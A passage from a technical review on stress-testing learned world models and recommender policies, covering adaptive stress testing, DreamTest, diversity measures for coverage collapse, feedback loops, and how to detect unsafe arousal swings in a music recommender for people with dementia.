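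Shi and colleagues combine small edits with a wider search. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of each untested input and how uncertain that estimate is. The search then tries inputs whose estimated scores are bad or uncertain, along with one-field edits of the worst inputs so far. They tested it on 12,016 possible set-ups of a simulated robot block-pushing task, allowing 64 tests per run. The combined method found a severe error in 54.7% of runs, compared with 40.6% for the Gaussian process alone and 10.9% for random search. Its advantage over the Gaussian process alone could be due to chance (p = 0.061), and on simpler inputs a standard search sometimes did as well.

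The search was for mistakes in a world model's predictions, not bad choices by a policy. A recommender team could use the same method to find both, since it would help to know where the simulator is unreliable before trusting it to judge a policy.

### Adaptive stress testing

The searches above choose a starting point and then let the rollout run. Adaptive stress testing also controls what happens during the rollout, and looks for the likeliest path to a failure. Lee and colleagues date the method to 2015 and developed it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. A learned adversary chooses disturbances, such as how the pilots fly when they have no instruction to follow. Its goal is

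$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation and $E$ is the set of failures. The adversary learns from a reward with three parts. It receives a bonus if the run ends in failure. If the run ends safely, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which is how far the run was from failing. At every other step it receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, so unlikely disturbances cost more.

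In a recommender, the disturbances would be the listener's responses. Suppose a policy fails after five responses that each have a probability of 0.3, and also after four responses with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.001. The first path has a probability of about 0.0024 and the second about 0.0007. The adversary would therefore choose the first, even though most of the responses in the second are ordinary. Comparing paths this way requires a world model that gives the probabilities of different responses. AMRS predicts a single value each for engagement, valence and arousal, so its developers would have to extend it.

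Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18, with the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers chose starting positions likely to cause trouble, so this is not a real-world failure rate. In some of the 18, a pilot first manoeuvred against the system's instruction and only then complied, which pilots don't normally do. An expert therefore needs to review the results even when the search is for likely failures. The researchers also can't tell whether the other 82 encounters were safe or the search missed their failures.

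Another version of the method compares two systems. It runs the new and old systems side by side with the same random inputs, and rewards the adversary when the new one fails and the old one doesn't. This would suit a recommender team deciding whether to replace a production policy, because it finds histories where the replacement would do worse and ignores those that both policies handle badly.

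*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning reached more likely failures than the tree search used for aircraft, and reached them more efficiently. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn that because the method favors likely steps, an adversary may learn to take only those and never reach a failure, especially without a miss distance to guide it. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems with few useful rewards, and found failures in simulated encounters between a car and a pedestrian where other reinforcement-learning methods could not.

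*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) lists further uses of the method on electric ferries and on language models that make plans, where the adversary searches through changes to the prompt. The most recent work on ships shows how hard it is to keep an adversary realistic. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) explain that an adversary controlling another ship's acceleration at short intervals tends to make that ship move jerkily or chase its victim. An earlier version of their method let the adversary choose only occasional waypoints, each closer to the ship's destination. This made the paths more believable, but the search found only near-collisions.

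The new version adds more adversary ships and a reward that discourages abrupt turns, and it produces collisions. The trained adversary also worked against a different version of the collision-avoidance system. A recommender team could put similar limits on simulated listeners, for instance by ruling out a listener who loves and hates the same song within a minute.

### DreamTest: using a world model to choose the tests

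*DreamTest* (October 2026) uses a learned world model to choose which tests to run in full. The researchers evaluated it on three trained policies. In Parking, a car must reach a given slot without hitting anything, and the tester can vary the slot, the car's starting position and which other slots are occupied. In Humanoid, a simulated body must stay upright for 300 steps from a slightly disturbed pose. In DonkeyCar, a car steers by camera around a track whose shape the tester can change.

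The world model learns from the log of the policy's training, which records what happened at each step of each episode. It is a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Most such models start from a few real observations, but a new test set-up has none, so DreamTest learns to produce the starting state from a description of the set-up. At each step, the model predicts the policy's next action and updates its state. It then predicts the probability $\hat d$ that the episode ends there and the probability $\hat y$ that such an ending would be a failure. The model also takes the description as input at every step, so the shape of a bend is still available when the simulated car reaches it.

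DreamTest runs $K$ rollouts for each set-up $c$ and combines them into one failure score:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t S_{k,t-1}\,\hat d_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}, \qquad S_{k,t} = \prod_{j \le t}\big(1-\hat d_{k,j}\big)$$

$S_{k,t-1}$ is the probability that rollout $k$ is still running when it reaches step $t$. Suppose a rollout has a 20% chance of ending at the first step and otherwise ends at the second. If the chance that the ending is a failure is 90% at the first step and 30% at the second, the rollout's score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.42. The researchers use the score only to rank set-ups. They showed the model extra failures during training, so a score of 0.42 doesn't mean a 42% chance of failing.

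DreamTest ranked likely failures better than five models that predict failure directly from the description, without simulating the episode. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when real failures come near the top of the list. A random order would score about the same as the failure rate, which was 1.4% for Parking, 6.6% for Humanoid and 12.8% for DonkeyCar. DreamTest scored 0.120, 0.198 and 0.422 respectively, while the best of the other models in each case scored 0.061, 0.177 and 0.304.

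The researchers also built five test sets that differed from the training data, which is closer to what a stress test needs:

| Shifted test set | DreamTest | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Parking: slots absent from training | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| Parking: starting positions outside the training range | 0.203 | 0.083 |
| Humanoid: the 20% of poses with the most unusual torso height | 0.298 | 0.231 |
| Humanoid: the most unusual 5% | 0.327 | 0.303 |
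| DonkeyCar: the 20% of tracks with the most curvature | 0.475 | 0.329 |

DreamTest had the highest average on all five, but its lead over the best rival was not statistically significant for the unseen slots or the most unusual 5% of poses. The low score on unseen slots is a concern when testing new users, because a model can beat its rivals on unfamiliar cases and still rank those cases poorly.

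Simulating the whole episode helped most when failures developed gradually. With the same trained network, skipping the rollout lowered the DonkeyCar score on the original training-log labels from 0.393 to 0.177, and simulating half the episode gave 0.293. Skipping the rollout barely affected the Humanoid score, because the starting pose largely determines whether the body falls. Music sessions are probably more like DonkeyCar, because each song affects the history the policy uses to pick the next one.

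The researchers then had each method propose 50 set-ups and ran them in the original simulator. They counted a failure as novel only if its set-up didn't match a failure already in the training log. The table gives averages over ten runs, using the best search method for each model. Each model is an ensemble that averages the scores of ten separately trained copies.

| Benchmark | DreamTest's best search | Novel failures, DreamTest | Novel failures, best rival | Share of DreamTest's 50 proposals |
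|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | Hill climbing | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% |
| Humanoid | Ranking | 21.5 | 17.6 | 43% |
| DonkeyCar | Ranking | 12.2 | 6.8 | 24% |

DreamTest's lead was statistically significant on Parking and DonkeyCar but not on Humanoid (p = 0.10). The search was worth doing, because random testing found fewer than one novel failure per run on Parking and DonkeyCar and no more than four on Humanoid. Averaging ten copies also helped. A single copy found only 10.2 novel failures on Parking, 12.7 on DonkeyCar and 7.7 on Humanoid. Chan and colleagues' ten data splits may already have given them what they needed to build an ensemble.

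Even so, between 57% and 76% of the proposals were not new failures. Some of those set-ups were safe, and others failed but only repeated known cases, particularly when the search started from old failures. On DonkeyCar, evolutionary search with DreamTest produced an average of 36.8 failures per run, of which 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log. Someone therefore has to check each proposed failure, even when it comes from the best available model.

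During its search, DreamTest predicts the tested policy's actions instead of running the policy, which also introduces error. The predictions accounted for 82% of the variation in the policy's actions on Parking, 79% on Humanoid and 64% on DonkeyCar. The paper lists querying the real policy as future work. A recommender team can avoid this error by running its real policy on every simulated history, so that only the listener's responses are predicted.

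### Checking and grouping the failures

DreamTest could check every proposed failure in the original simulator. A recommender team has no such simulator of its listeners, and trying a suspected failure on a vulnerable person would defeat the purpose of the test. The remaining checks are weaker but can still remove many false alarms.

A search picks out extreme scores, and some scores are extreme only by luck or because the world model is wrong. Shi and colleagues therefore freeze the list of failures when the search ends, then rerun each input with new random seeds. They also run its neighbours, which are inputs with one field moved to the next allowed value. In the block-pushing task, the average error score around the worst inputs was 1.252, compared with at most 0.608 around the comparison points, so the search had found regions of bad predictions and not just isolated points.

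In the music example, a failure that occurs at a starting arousal of 0.95 but not at 0.94 or 0.96 is probably a quirk of the world model. If it occurs everywhere above 0.85, it is more worrying, and developers know which range needs a guardrail. But a world model can also be wrong across a whole range. A stronger check is to repeat the rollout in a second world model that learned from different data, and to ask someone who knows the listeners, such as a music therapist, whether the predicted responses are believable.

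Saved failures also go out of date when the policy changes. DreamTest reran old set-ups with the finished policies and found that the result had changed for 2.0% of them on Parking, 7.9% on Humanoid and 10.0% on DonkeyCar. Some failures had become passes, and vice versa. A recommender team should therefore rerun its whole collection on the exact version it plans to release, including histories that earlier versions handled well.

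Grouping similar failures keeps many versions of one problem from being counted as separate problems. DreamTest recorded how each failure unfolded, such as the path of the parked car or the height of the falling torso, and grouped similar records with k-means, a standard clustering method. The number of groups chosen can change which method appears to find the most varied failures. The evaluation used every number from 2 to 40, and DreamTest covered the most groups in most comparisons. For a music policy, each record could contain the songs and the predicted arousal after each one.

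Failures that look alike can have different causes. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which tests language-model agents, groups failures by cause, then writes new tests that keep the suspected cause but change the surrounding conditions. Suppose a music policy plays loud marches to agitated listeners who have never rated a song, and the tester suspects the missing ratings are the cause. The tester can repeat the run for agitated listeners with different tastes, first without ratings and then with them. If the marches play without ratings but stop when ratings are added, the missing ratings are probably the cause.

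## How does a simulated test reveal coverage collapse?

The search methods described so far score one rollout at a time, which is enough to detect a swing in arousal. But a single five-song rollout can't show that a policy has narrowed to a few songs, because it never contains more than five. A tester has to compare many rollouts, for example by raising every test user's starting arousal to 0.95, running the policy from both the altered and original histories, and counting the different songs in each set of rollouts.

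A drop in the count can be appropriate, since agitated listeners may all need quiet music. It is worrying if the catalogue holds hundreds of suitable songs but the policy plays the same six to everyone.

### Four measures of variety

Chan and colleagues track four measures. *Catalogue coverage* is the share of the catalogue that appears at least once in the rollouts. *Normalised entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its recommendations, from 0 if one song gets them all to 1 if every song gets the same number. The *Gini coefficient* measures how unevenly they are spread, from 0 if all songs get equal shares to close to 1 if a few get nearly everything. *Within-list diversity*, or ILD, measures how different the songs in a single rollout sound.

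Suppose the catalogue has $n$ songs and the rollouts contain $m$ recommendations, of which song $i$ receives $c_i$, a share of $p_i = c_i/m$. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, give formulas for the first three measures that amount to

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{i : c_i > 0\}|}{n}, \qquad H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i, \qquad G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(2j-n-1)\,c_{(j)}}{n\,m}$$

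where $c_{(1)}, \ldots, c_{(n)}$ are the counts in order from smallest to largest. Songs that the policy never plays add nothing to the entropy. For a rollout of $L$ songs, the fourth measure is

$$\text{ILD} = \frac{1}{\bar d}\cdot\frac{2}{L(L-1)}\sum_{k<l}\big(1-\cos(s_k, s_l)\big)$$

where $s_k$ is the list of numbers that describes the sound of song $k$, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between songs in the whole catalogue. An ILD of 1 means that the songs in a rollout differ as much as songs picked at random.

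The table applies the first three measures to a catalogue of ten songs and four five-song rollouts, which makes 20 recommendations.

| How the policy uses its 20 recommendations | Coverage | Normalised entropy | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every song twice | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Four songs, five times each | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| One song 16 times, four others once each | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.8 |
| One song 20 times | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.9 |

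The policy in the third row has better coverage than the one in the second, but worse entropy and a worse Gini, because it plays most of its five songs only once. The last row shows the worst possible policy, yet its coverage is above 0 and its Gini is below 1. Rampisela and colleagues warn that some measures with a nominal range of 0 to 1 can't reach either end in practice, which makes a single score hard to interpret.

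None of these three measures depends on who hears which song. The policy in the second row could play each of four listeners a different song five times, or play all four songs to everyone, and its scores would be the same. But if all pairs of different songs are equally far apart, the ILD would be 0 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

Entropy is easier to picture as an effective number of songs, $n^H$, which is the number of songs that would give the same entropy if the policy played them equally often. It is 4 in the second row and 2.2 in the third. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) places this number in the family of Hill numbers, which the ecologist Mark Hill introduced in 1973 to measure species diversity.

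Catalogue coverage differs from data coverage, which is how well the logs represent the situations and actions a policy would produce. LUCID's logs contain 5,992 of the catalogue's 6,988 songs, but too few plays per song to show how most songs work after most kinds of history. A policy that picks songs at random therefore has poor data coverage despite its high catalogue coverage, while one that plays the same ten well-documented songs to everyone may have good data coverage even though it has collapsed.

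### The music recommender's results

The next table gives the diversity results Chan and colleagues report for their four policies. The number of songs played and the effective number are calculated from those results.

| Policy | Coverage | Songs played | Normalised entropy | Effective number of songs | ILD | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.287 | 2,006 | 0.853 | 1,900 | 0.997 | 0.750 |
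| Copycat | 0.029 | 203 | 0.450 | 54 | 2.166 | 0.993 |
| DPO | 0.022 | 154 | 0.478 | 69 | 1.763 | 0.993 |
| Greedy | 0.002 | 14 | 0.221 | 7 | 0.480 | 0.999 |

Greedy's coverage has clearly collapsed, as it plays about 14 songs from a catalogue of nearly 7,000. DPO is harder to compare with Copycat because preference training cut coverage by about a quarter but raised the entropy. This means DPO plays fewer songs than Copycat but spreads its recommendations more evenly among them.

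The Gini coefficient is 0.993 for both policies because it can vary only within a narrow range. Every song that a policy never plays raises it, so it can't fall below 1 minus the coverage, which is 0.971 for Copycat and 0.978 for DPO. Leaving out the unplayed songs gives a more useful figure, $1 - (1-G)/\text{coverage}$, which is about 0.76 for Copycat and 0.68 for DPO and agrees with the entropy.

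Copycat uses only 3% of the catalogue, but it has a high ILD because the songs within a session differ about twice as much as random songs do. A policy could get this result by switching between a few songs that sound very different from each other, so a high ILD doesn't rule out coverage collapse.

Chan and colleagues say that a collapsed policy has coverage, entropy and ILD near zero and a Gini near 1. An alarm that required all four signs would miss Greedy, whose entropy and ILD are well above zero. An alarm that used only the Gini would also go off for DPO, whose Gini is near 1. Coverage and the effective number of songs separate the policies better.

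### Why coverage needs a sample size

Random can pick any song in the catalogue, so a coverage of 0.287 looks far too low. The explanation is the size of the test. About 94 test users, with five starting windows each and five songs per rollout, make 2,350 recommendations. Even if no song ever repeated, coverage could not exceed 2,350/6,988, or 0.336. Uniform random choice does repeat some songs, and its expected coverage is

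$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{m} \approx 1-e^{-m/n} = 1-e^{-2350/6988} \approx 0.286$$

The total of 2,350 is an inference from the set-up, but it fits the results closely. It also implies a normalised entropy of 0.852 and a Gini of 0.751 for Random, where Chan and colleagues report 0.853 and 0.750.

A coverage figure therefore means little without the number of recommendations behind it. With ten times as many recommendations, Random's coverage would rise to about 0.97. With only six test users (150 recommendations), it could not exceed 0.021, which is less than DPO's reported 0.022. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2026) finds a wider problem of this kind: researchers often use a measure without knowing which recommendations would produce its best or worst score.

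Very large tests mislead in the other direction, by making a narrow policy look diverse. *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* (2017) warns against counting distinct items when users far outnumber the catalogue. If the test is long enough, a policy that gives one song 99% of its recommendations can still play every other song once, and so have perfect coverage even though its effective number of songs is tiny.

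Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count species. They draw a rarefaction curve, which shows how many species a sample contains as the sample grows. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) shows that the total number of species depends on the far end of this curve, which a limited sample can't determine, while measures that give less weight to rare species are easier to estimate. A recommender team can enlarge its sample more easily than ecologists can, by running more rollouts. If the curve flattens at 150 songs, the policy probably recommends only those songs for the kinds of history in the test. If the curve is still climbing, the test was too small to show whether the policy is limited to a fixed set of songs.

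The same reasoning allows a rough check on Copycat, Chan and colleagues' reference policy. The production policy played 5,992 different songs in 57,822 logged interactions. Each song would have at least a 4.1% chance of appearing in a random sample of 2,350 of those interactions, so the sample would contain at least 244 different songs on average. The true figure is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that the policy played almost every song just once. Copycat played about 203. Part of the gap may arise because the sample would draw on all 939 users and Copycat's rollouts on only 94. Still, Copycat seems narrower than the policy it imitates, so finding that DPO is about as varied as Copycat doesn't show that it is as varied as the production policy it would replace.

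### Why optimisation narrows a policy

A policy that always picks the highest prediction can collapse even if many songs are almost equally good. Suppose the predicted utility of song $a$ after history $h$ splits into three parts:

$$\hat U(h,a) = f(h) + g(a) + \varepsilon(h,a)$$

Here $f$ is how well this listener tends to feel whatever plays, $g$ is the song's general effect, and $\varepsilon$ is how well the song suits this listener in particular. Since $f$ is the same for every song, it can't affect the choice. If one song has a $g$ of 0.10, every other song has at most 0.08, and $\varepsilon$ never changes a score by more than 0.005, then a lead of 0.02 is enough for the first song to get 100% of the recommendations.

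Errors make this worse, because the highest of 6,988 predictions is likely to be one that is too high. If the world model overrates a song for every listener, that song can rank first for everyone. The music recommender gives some reason to suspect this. Greedy's predicted valence is three times Random's, so the predictions depend heavily on which songs play, yet the world model predicted real listeners' reports almost as well without knowing the recommended song. However, the production policy may have chosen songs that were all about equally suitable, in which case knowing the song would barely improve predictions on the logs.

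A policy can predict every next item correctly and still produce a narrow, poor session if it treats each choice separately. *SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet et al., 2024) describes a hand-built simulator in which users get bored with a topic they have seen too often. A greedy policy that knew each user's true tastes left the user bored in about half the steps and got around 50 clicks per session. A policy trained to maximise clicks over the whole session got close to 70 and kept boredom low. The boredom rule is hand-written, so these results don't measure how quickly real people tire of repetition.

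Preference training has a similar gap, since its objective usually has no term for variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on language models, says developers commonly add a KL penalty to keep some of the original model's diversity, but it also cites research that attributes a loss of diversity to the KL term itself. For AMRS, the penalty can at most preserve the little variety that Copycat had.

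### When caution favours what is already popular

Another way to stop a policy from exploiting a world model is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward where the model is uncertain. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, found that this can also narrow the range of items the policy recommends. The world model is least certain about items that the old policy rarely showed, so the penalty falls mainly on them. Popular items then get even more of the recommendations, which is called the Matthew effect.

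Their remedy adds a second term to the predicted reward $\hat r$:

$$\tilde r(h,a) = \hat r(h,a) - \lambda_1 P_U + \lambda_2 P_E$$

$P_U$ is the model's uncertainty. $P_E$ is higher in situations where the old policy tried many different items, so the new policy learns to steer towards histories followed by varied data.

The researchers trained policies in a learned user model and tested them on KuaiRec, a video dataset in which 1,411 users had watched all 3,327 test videos. This let them look up a real response to every recommendation. Popular categories are the 12 of 31 that together cover 80% of the items in the training data.

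| Training on KuaiRec | Reward per recommendation | Recommendations per session | Total reward | Share from popular categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.770 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 0.362 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 0.892 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 0.479 |
| Uncertainty penalty and variety term | 0.767 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 0.379 |

The uncertainty penalty improved each recommendation but made sessions shorter and less varied. Adding the variety term more than doubled session length. That gain depends partly on the test's rules, because a session ended whenever the policy repeated a category too soon.

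They also looked for harm from repetition in real logs of 27,285 video users and 120,322 music listeners. Among people with similar activity levels, those who saw or heard more repeats in a day were generally less likely to return the next day. This is a correlation, and people losing interest might fall back on familiar songs.

The share from popular categories is a crude measure of collapse. It was slightly higher with the variety term than with no penalty, although sessions lasted far longer. *DARLR* (2025) evaluates a later method with the same measure, but cautions that the measure doesn't support absolute comparisons between methods and treats any value in a reasonable range as acceptable. The underlying problem is still open. *Reward Balancing Revisited* (2025) redesigns the world model to capture uncertainty better, but leaves penalties that better promote diversity to future work.

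### Feedback loops

So far the policy has stayed fixed. In a running service, developers retrain it on responses to its own recommendations, so a song that it stops playing also stops producing evidence that might bring it back. Bai, Guan and Wang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation*, saw this in a small simulation with 50 items. Once their policy had identified items with high rewards, it recommended them more often and had fewer chances to learn about the rest. (Their "coverage@r" measures how many of the truly best items the policy finds, so it isn't catalogue coverage.)

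Other early evidence also came from simulations. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, credit Chaney and colleagues (2018) with showing how small initial biases grow as users and algorithms adapt to each other, and Jiang and colleagues (2019) with showing that reinforcement by the algorithm narrows what people see.

*On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulated 50 rounds of recommendations from eight personalised algorithms on four datasets. In each round, every user picked one item at random from a list of 30, and the researchers retrained the algorithm with those picks. Several algorithms, including two highly accurate linear models, covered less of the catalogue as the rounds went on. Recommendations became more concentrated for almost every algorithm. Because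 the users chose at random, their tastes can't explain the narrowing.

The variety of one person's choices can change differently from variety across all users. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues simulated Amazon shoppers and reported that individuals bought a wider variety of items while total demand concentrated on a few popular ones. Their 2026 study added music listeners and followed both groups over 24 simulated months. When simulated users accepted recommendations more often, each listener's choices were more varied at the end. But at any given acceptance rate, individual variety fell month after month with every algorithm.

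That fall also occurred when users ignored the recommender completely. The researchers' rule for independent choices draws 40% of the options from items the user already favours, so the rule probably causes some of the fall. The recommender most clearly affects overall concentration. With an algorithm called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient of Amazon purchases was 0.71 if nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 if everybody did. The changes were much smaller in the music data, so a result from one catalogue may not carry over to another.

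AMRS's five-song rollouts can't reveal this kind of collapse because the policy never retrains during them. A test for it would need to add simulated sessions to the logs, retrain the policy, and measure coverage again after each round.

### New users

A listener with no history is the easiest case to simulate, but the results are also the easiest to misread. AMRS's policy predicts what the next song should sound like and picks the closest match in the catalogue. As described, the policy is deterministic, so the same history always leads to the same song. The world model also returns a single prediction for each response. A thousand rollouts from an empty history would therefore produce the same five songs each time, for a coverage of 0.0007. This is lower than Greedy's coverage, but it reflects only one test repeated a thousand times.

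To learn more, the tester has to vary what can differ between newcomers. The tester could try 100 combinations of starting valence and arousal, or replace the world model's predicted ratings with chosen ones. If a newcomer may like or dislike each of the first four songs, there are 16 sequences of ratings, and a policy that responds to every rating could play up to 31 different songs from a single starting point. A policy that plays the same five songs in all 16 cases does not use the ratings.

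Giving every newcomer the same first song can be reasonable, since the system knows nothing else about them. Newcomers still getting the same lists as each other after responding differently is more worrying. The world model may contribute to this because, with little history, its predictions may depend mostly on the song and give every newcomer nearly the same ranking.

The coverage results for AMRS don't settle the question, because the rollouts started from windows of at least ten tokens. An overall coverage figure could also hide the problem. Suppose 900 established users receive 150 different songs between them, while 100 new users all receive the same five, which are among the 150. Overall coverage is 150 songs with or without the new users. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) makes a similar point with an example of two algorithms that have the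 same coverage and Gini but treat users differently.

Testers therefore need to report coverage separately for new users and for other groups that matter, such as listeners with dementia. The groups must have the same number of recommendations, or the one with fewer will look as if it has narrower coverage for that reason alone. In the example, the tester could draw 100 established users at random, run the same number of rollouts for them as for the 100 newcomers, and compare the two counts.

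## How does a simulated test reveal unsafe swings?

Unlike coverage collapse, a swing in arousal can show up in a single rollout. Whether the tester finds it depends on how they measure the change.

### Three measures of change

Let $a_0$ be arousal before the session and $a_1, \ldots, a_L$ the predicted arousal after each of $L$ songs. A swing can then mean any of these:

$$\text{largest step} = \max_t |a_t - a_{t-1}|, \qquad \text{net change} = a_L - a_0, \qquad \text{largest excursion} = \max_{s<t} |a_t - a_s|$$

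The largest excursion is the distance between a session's highest and lowest points. The table shows the measures for two invented five-song sessions.

| Session | Before | Song 1 | Song 2 | Song 3 | Song 4 | Song 5 | Largest step | Net change | Largest excursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady climb | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| Up and back | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | +0.05 | 0.45 |

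In the steady climb, no song raises arousal by more than 0.10, but the listener goes from calm to highly activated. A tester who checked only the change after each song would pass this session. In the second session, the listener becomes very activated in the middle but ends almost where they started, so a tester who compared only the start and the end would miss the swing.

A five-song rollout could end before a slow climb does, because sessions in LUCID's logs average six or seven songs.

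### Looking at the worst sessions

Chan and colleagues report each policy's arousal as an average over all the songs in its rollouts, which can hide swings. The steady climb averages 0.60 over its five songs, the same as a session that stays at 0.60. Averaging the net changes across listeners can also hide swings, because one person's rise of 0.40 cancels another's fall of 0.40.

A tester can instead calculate the largest excursion $E_m$ for each of $M$ rollouts, and report the share that exceed a limit $c$:

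$$\text{share over the limit} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[E_m > c]$$

The 99th percentile of $E_m$ is also useful, but estimating it takes many rollouts. About 94 test users with five starting windows each give 470 rollouts, so the top 1% would contain about five, all of which could come from one listener.

An average improvement can hide patients who get worse. *Effectiveness of Non-Pharmacological Interventions for Agitation during Post-Traumatic Amnesia*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 14 patients who were confused after a brain injury. On average, music they liked reduced agitation more than relaxing classical music did, but three patients became more agitated. The trial's researchers attributed this to music with a strong beat and fast rhythm, such as heavy metal and rap. With so few patients, the true share who react badly could be anywhere from about 5% to 51%,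 and people with dementia may react differently.

### Why a swing might harm a listener

The main reason for concern is a theory about stress. *Individualised Music Playlist Based on the Iso‐Principle for De‐Escalating Agitation* (Cheung, Tse and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which dementia lowers the amount of stress a person can tolerate, so sounds and events that wouldn't bother other people can cause agitation. *Developing a music-based digital therapeutic to help manage the neuropsychiatric symptoms* (Russo, Mallik and colleagues, 2023), which sets out LUCID's clinical reasoning, suggests that damage to the front of the brain may eventually leave people unable to bring their arousal back down. If so, a song that overexcites them could upset them long after it ends. But *Toward Quantification of Agitation in People With Dementia Using Multimodal Sensing* acknowledges that the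 link between stress and agitation is still a hypothesis.

The sensations of arousal can themselves frighten people with anxiety. In *Reasons for music listening, preferred musical attributes, and choice of song lyrics*, 1,040 undergraduates named music they would choose in various situations, and those who were more afraid of physical sensations chose quieter music. This suggests that they avoid stimulating music, but it doesn't show that such music harms them.

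There is little direct evidence that music causes harm. *The effect of Baroque music on behavioural disturbances in patients with dementia* (Nair, Heim and colleagues, 2011) compared weeks with and without Baroque music in a care home and found 0.2 more disturbances per week with the music. The difference between afternoon and evening shifts was five times as large. The review *Effects of Music Therapy on Patients with Dementia* counts the result of this 75-patient trial as an adverse effect, but it also reports that six of eight studies based mainly on listening found less agitation.

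Larger reviews disagree about how much music helps. Russo and colleagues report that all but one of the trials they considered found a significant reduction in anxiety or agitation, but their count includes at least one trial in which the comparison group improved about as much. Cochrane's *Does music-based therapy help people with dementia?*, a 2025 review of 30 trials, pooled the effects. Compared with usual care, music changed agitation by −0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.17), so there was probably no average benefit. The trials reported no serious adverse events, but they recorded adverse effects inconsistently.

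An average effect near zero could mean that music does nothing, or that it calms some people and upsets others. Brief effects are also easy to miss. *Patient-Centered Outcome Measurement in Nursing Home-Based Pragmatic Trials* (McCreedy, Sisti et al., 2024) describes two trials of personalised music, with 976 and 850 nursing-home residents. Routine records and staff recall showed no effect on agitation, but researchers who watched residents at set times saw less non-aggressive agitation. If routine records can miss a brief benefit, they can presumably miss brief distress too.

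Trials may also leave out the people most at risk. Cheung and colleagues' planned trial excludes anyone with a known history of becoming agitated during a music intervention. That is sensible for a trial, but a stress test especially needs to represent these listeners.

Arousal swings could plausibly harm some listeners, and music has made agitation worse in a few cases. But these studies don't show how large a rise must be before it causes distress, so a limit such as 0.30 would have to come from clinical judgement.

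### One report per session, one prediction per song

AMRS's world model predicts arousal after every song, but listeners report it only before and after a session. The model's prediction after the second song is therefore a guess about what the listener would report if the session ended there. Some real sessions may have ended that early, but people who stop after two songs probably differ from those who keep listening.

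If the up-and-back session in the table had really happened, the log would contain only a rise from 0.30 to 0.35. A model that predicted a flat session would fit that log as well as one that predicted the peak. We can't tell from the data which is right, so neither the largest step nor the largest excursion has been checked against real listeners.

The rollouts create another mismatch. Chan and colleagues describe adding each predicted arousal value to the history along with the song, but real histories contain arousal values only at session boundaries. Unless the developers hide the extra values, the model has to predict from a kind of history that was absent from its training data.

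The developers could check net changes, because about three in five sessions have reports from both before and after. But the published accuracy is for arousal at the end of the session, which is easier to predict than the change. If arousal before and after a session had a correlation of 0.62, a model could match AMRS's R² of 37.9% from the starting value alone. That would help explain why AMRS did about as well without the recommended song. When Chan and colleagues withheld the earlier songs instead, the R² rose to 41.2%, a difference within the noise.

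Reyes-Consuelo, Kiss and Voisin (2026) found a similar pattern in *Data-Driven Virtual Reality Environment Recommendation for Long-Term Care Residents*. They used wearable sensors and staff observations to predict which of five virtual-reality scenes would keep each of 21 residents calm. Differences between residents explained most of what the models could predict, and four of the models made predictions that did not depend on the scene. The model they chose ranked pairs of scenes correctly 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

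They shuffled the scenes among the test sessions and checked whether the predictions got worse. The same check would work for AMRS. If shuffling the songs barely affected the accuracy of AMRS's arousal predictions, the model would be of little use for identifying which songs cause swings.

When the starting mood is extreme, a predicted swing may not be the song's doing. Someone who reports an arousal of 0.95 will usually report something closer to average next time, whatever they hear. The world model may have learned this, so its first prediction could be 0.75, which looks like a fall of 0.20 caused by the first song. To check, the tester can run several different songs from the same start. If arousal falls by about the same amount each time, the song isn't responsible.

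Russo and colleagues also caution that music that calms a healthy person may affect someone with dementia differently. For an earlier system, they collected separate ratings from 32 people with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia. Chan and colleagues combine clinical and wellness users in one dataset, so the model's overall accuracy doesn't show how well it predicts arousal for listeners with dementia.

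### Why predicted swings tend to be too small

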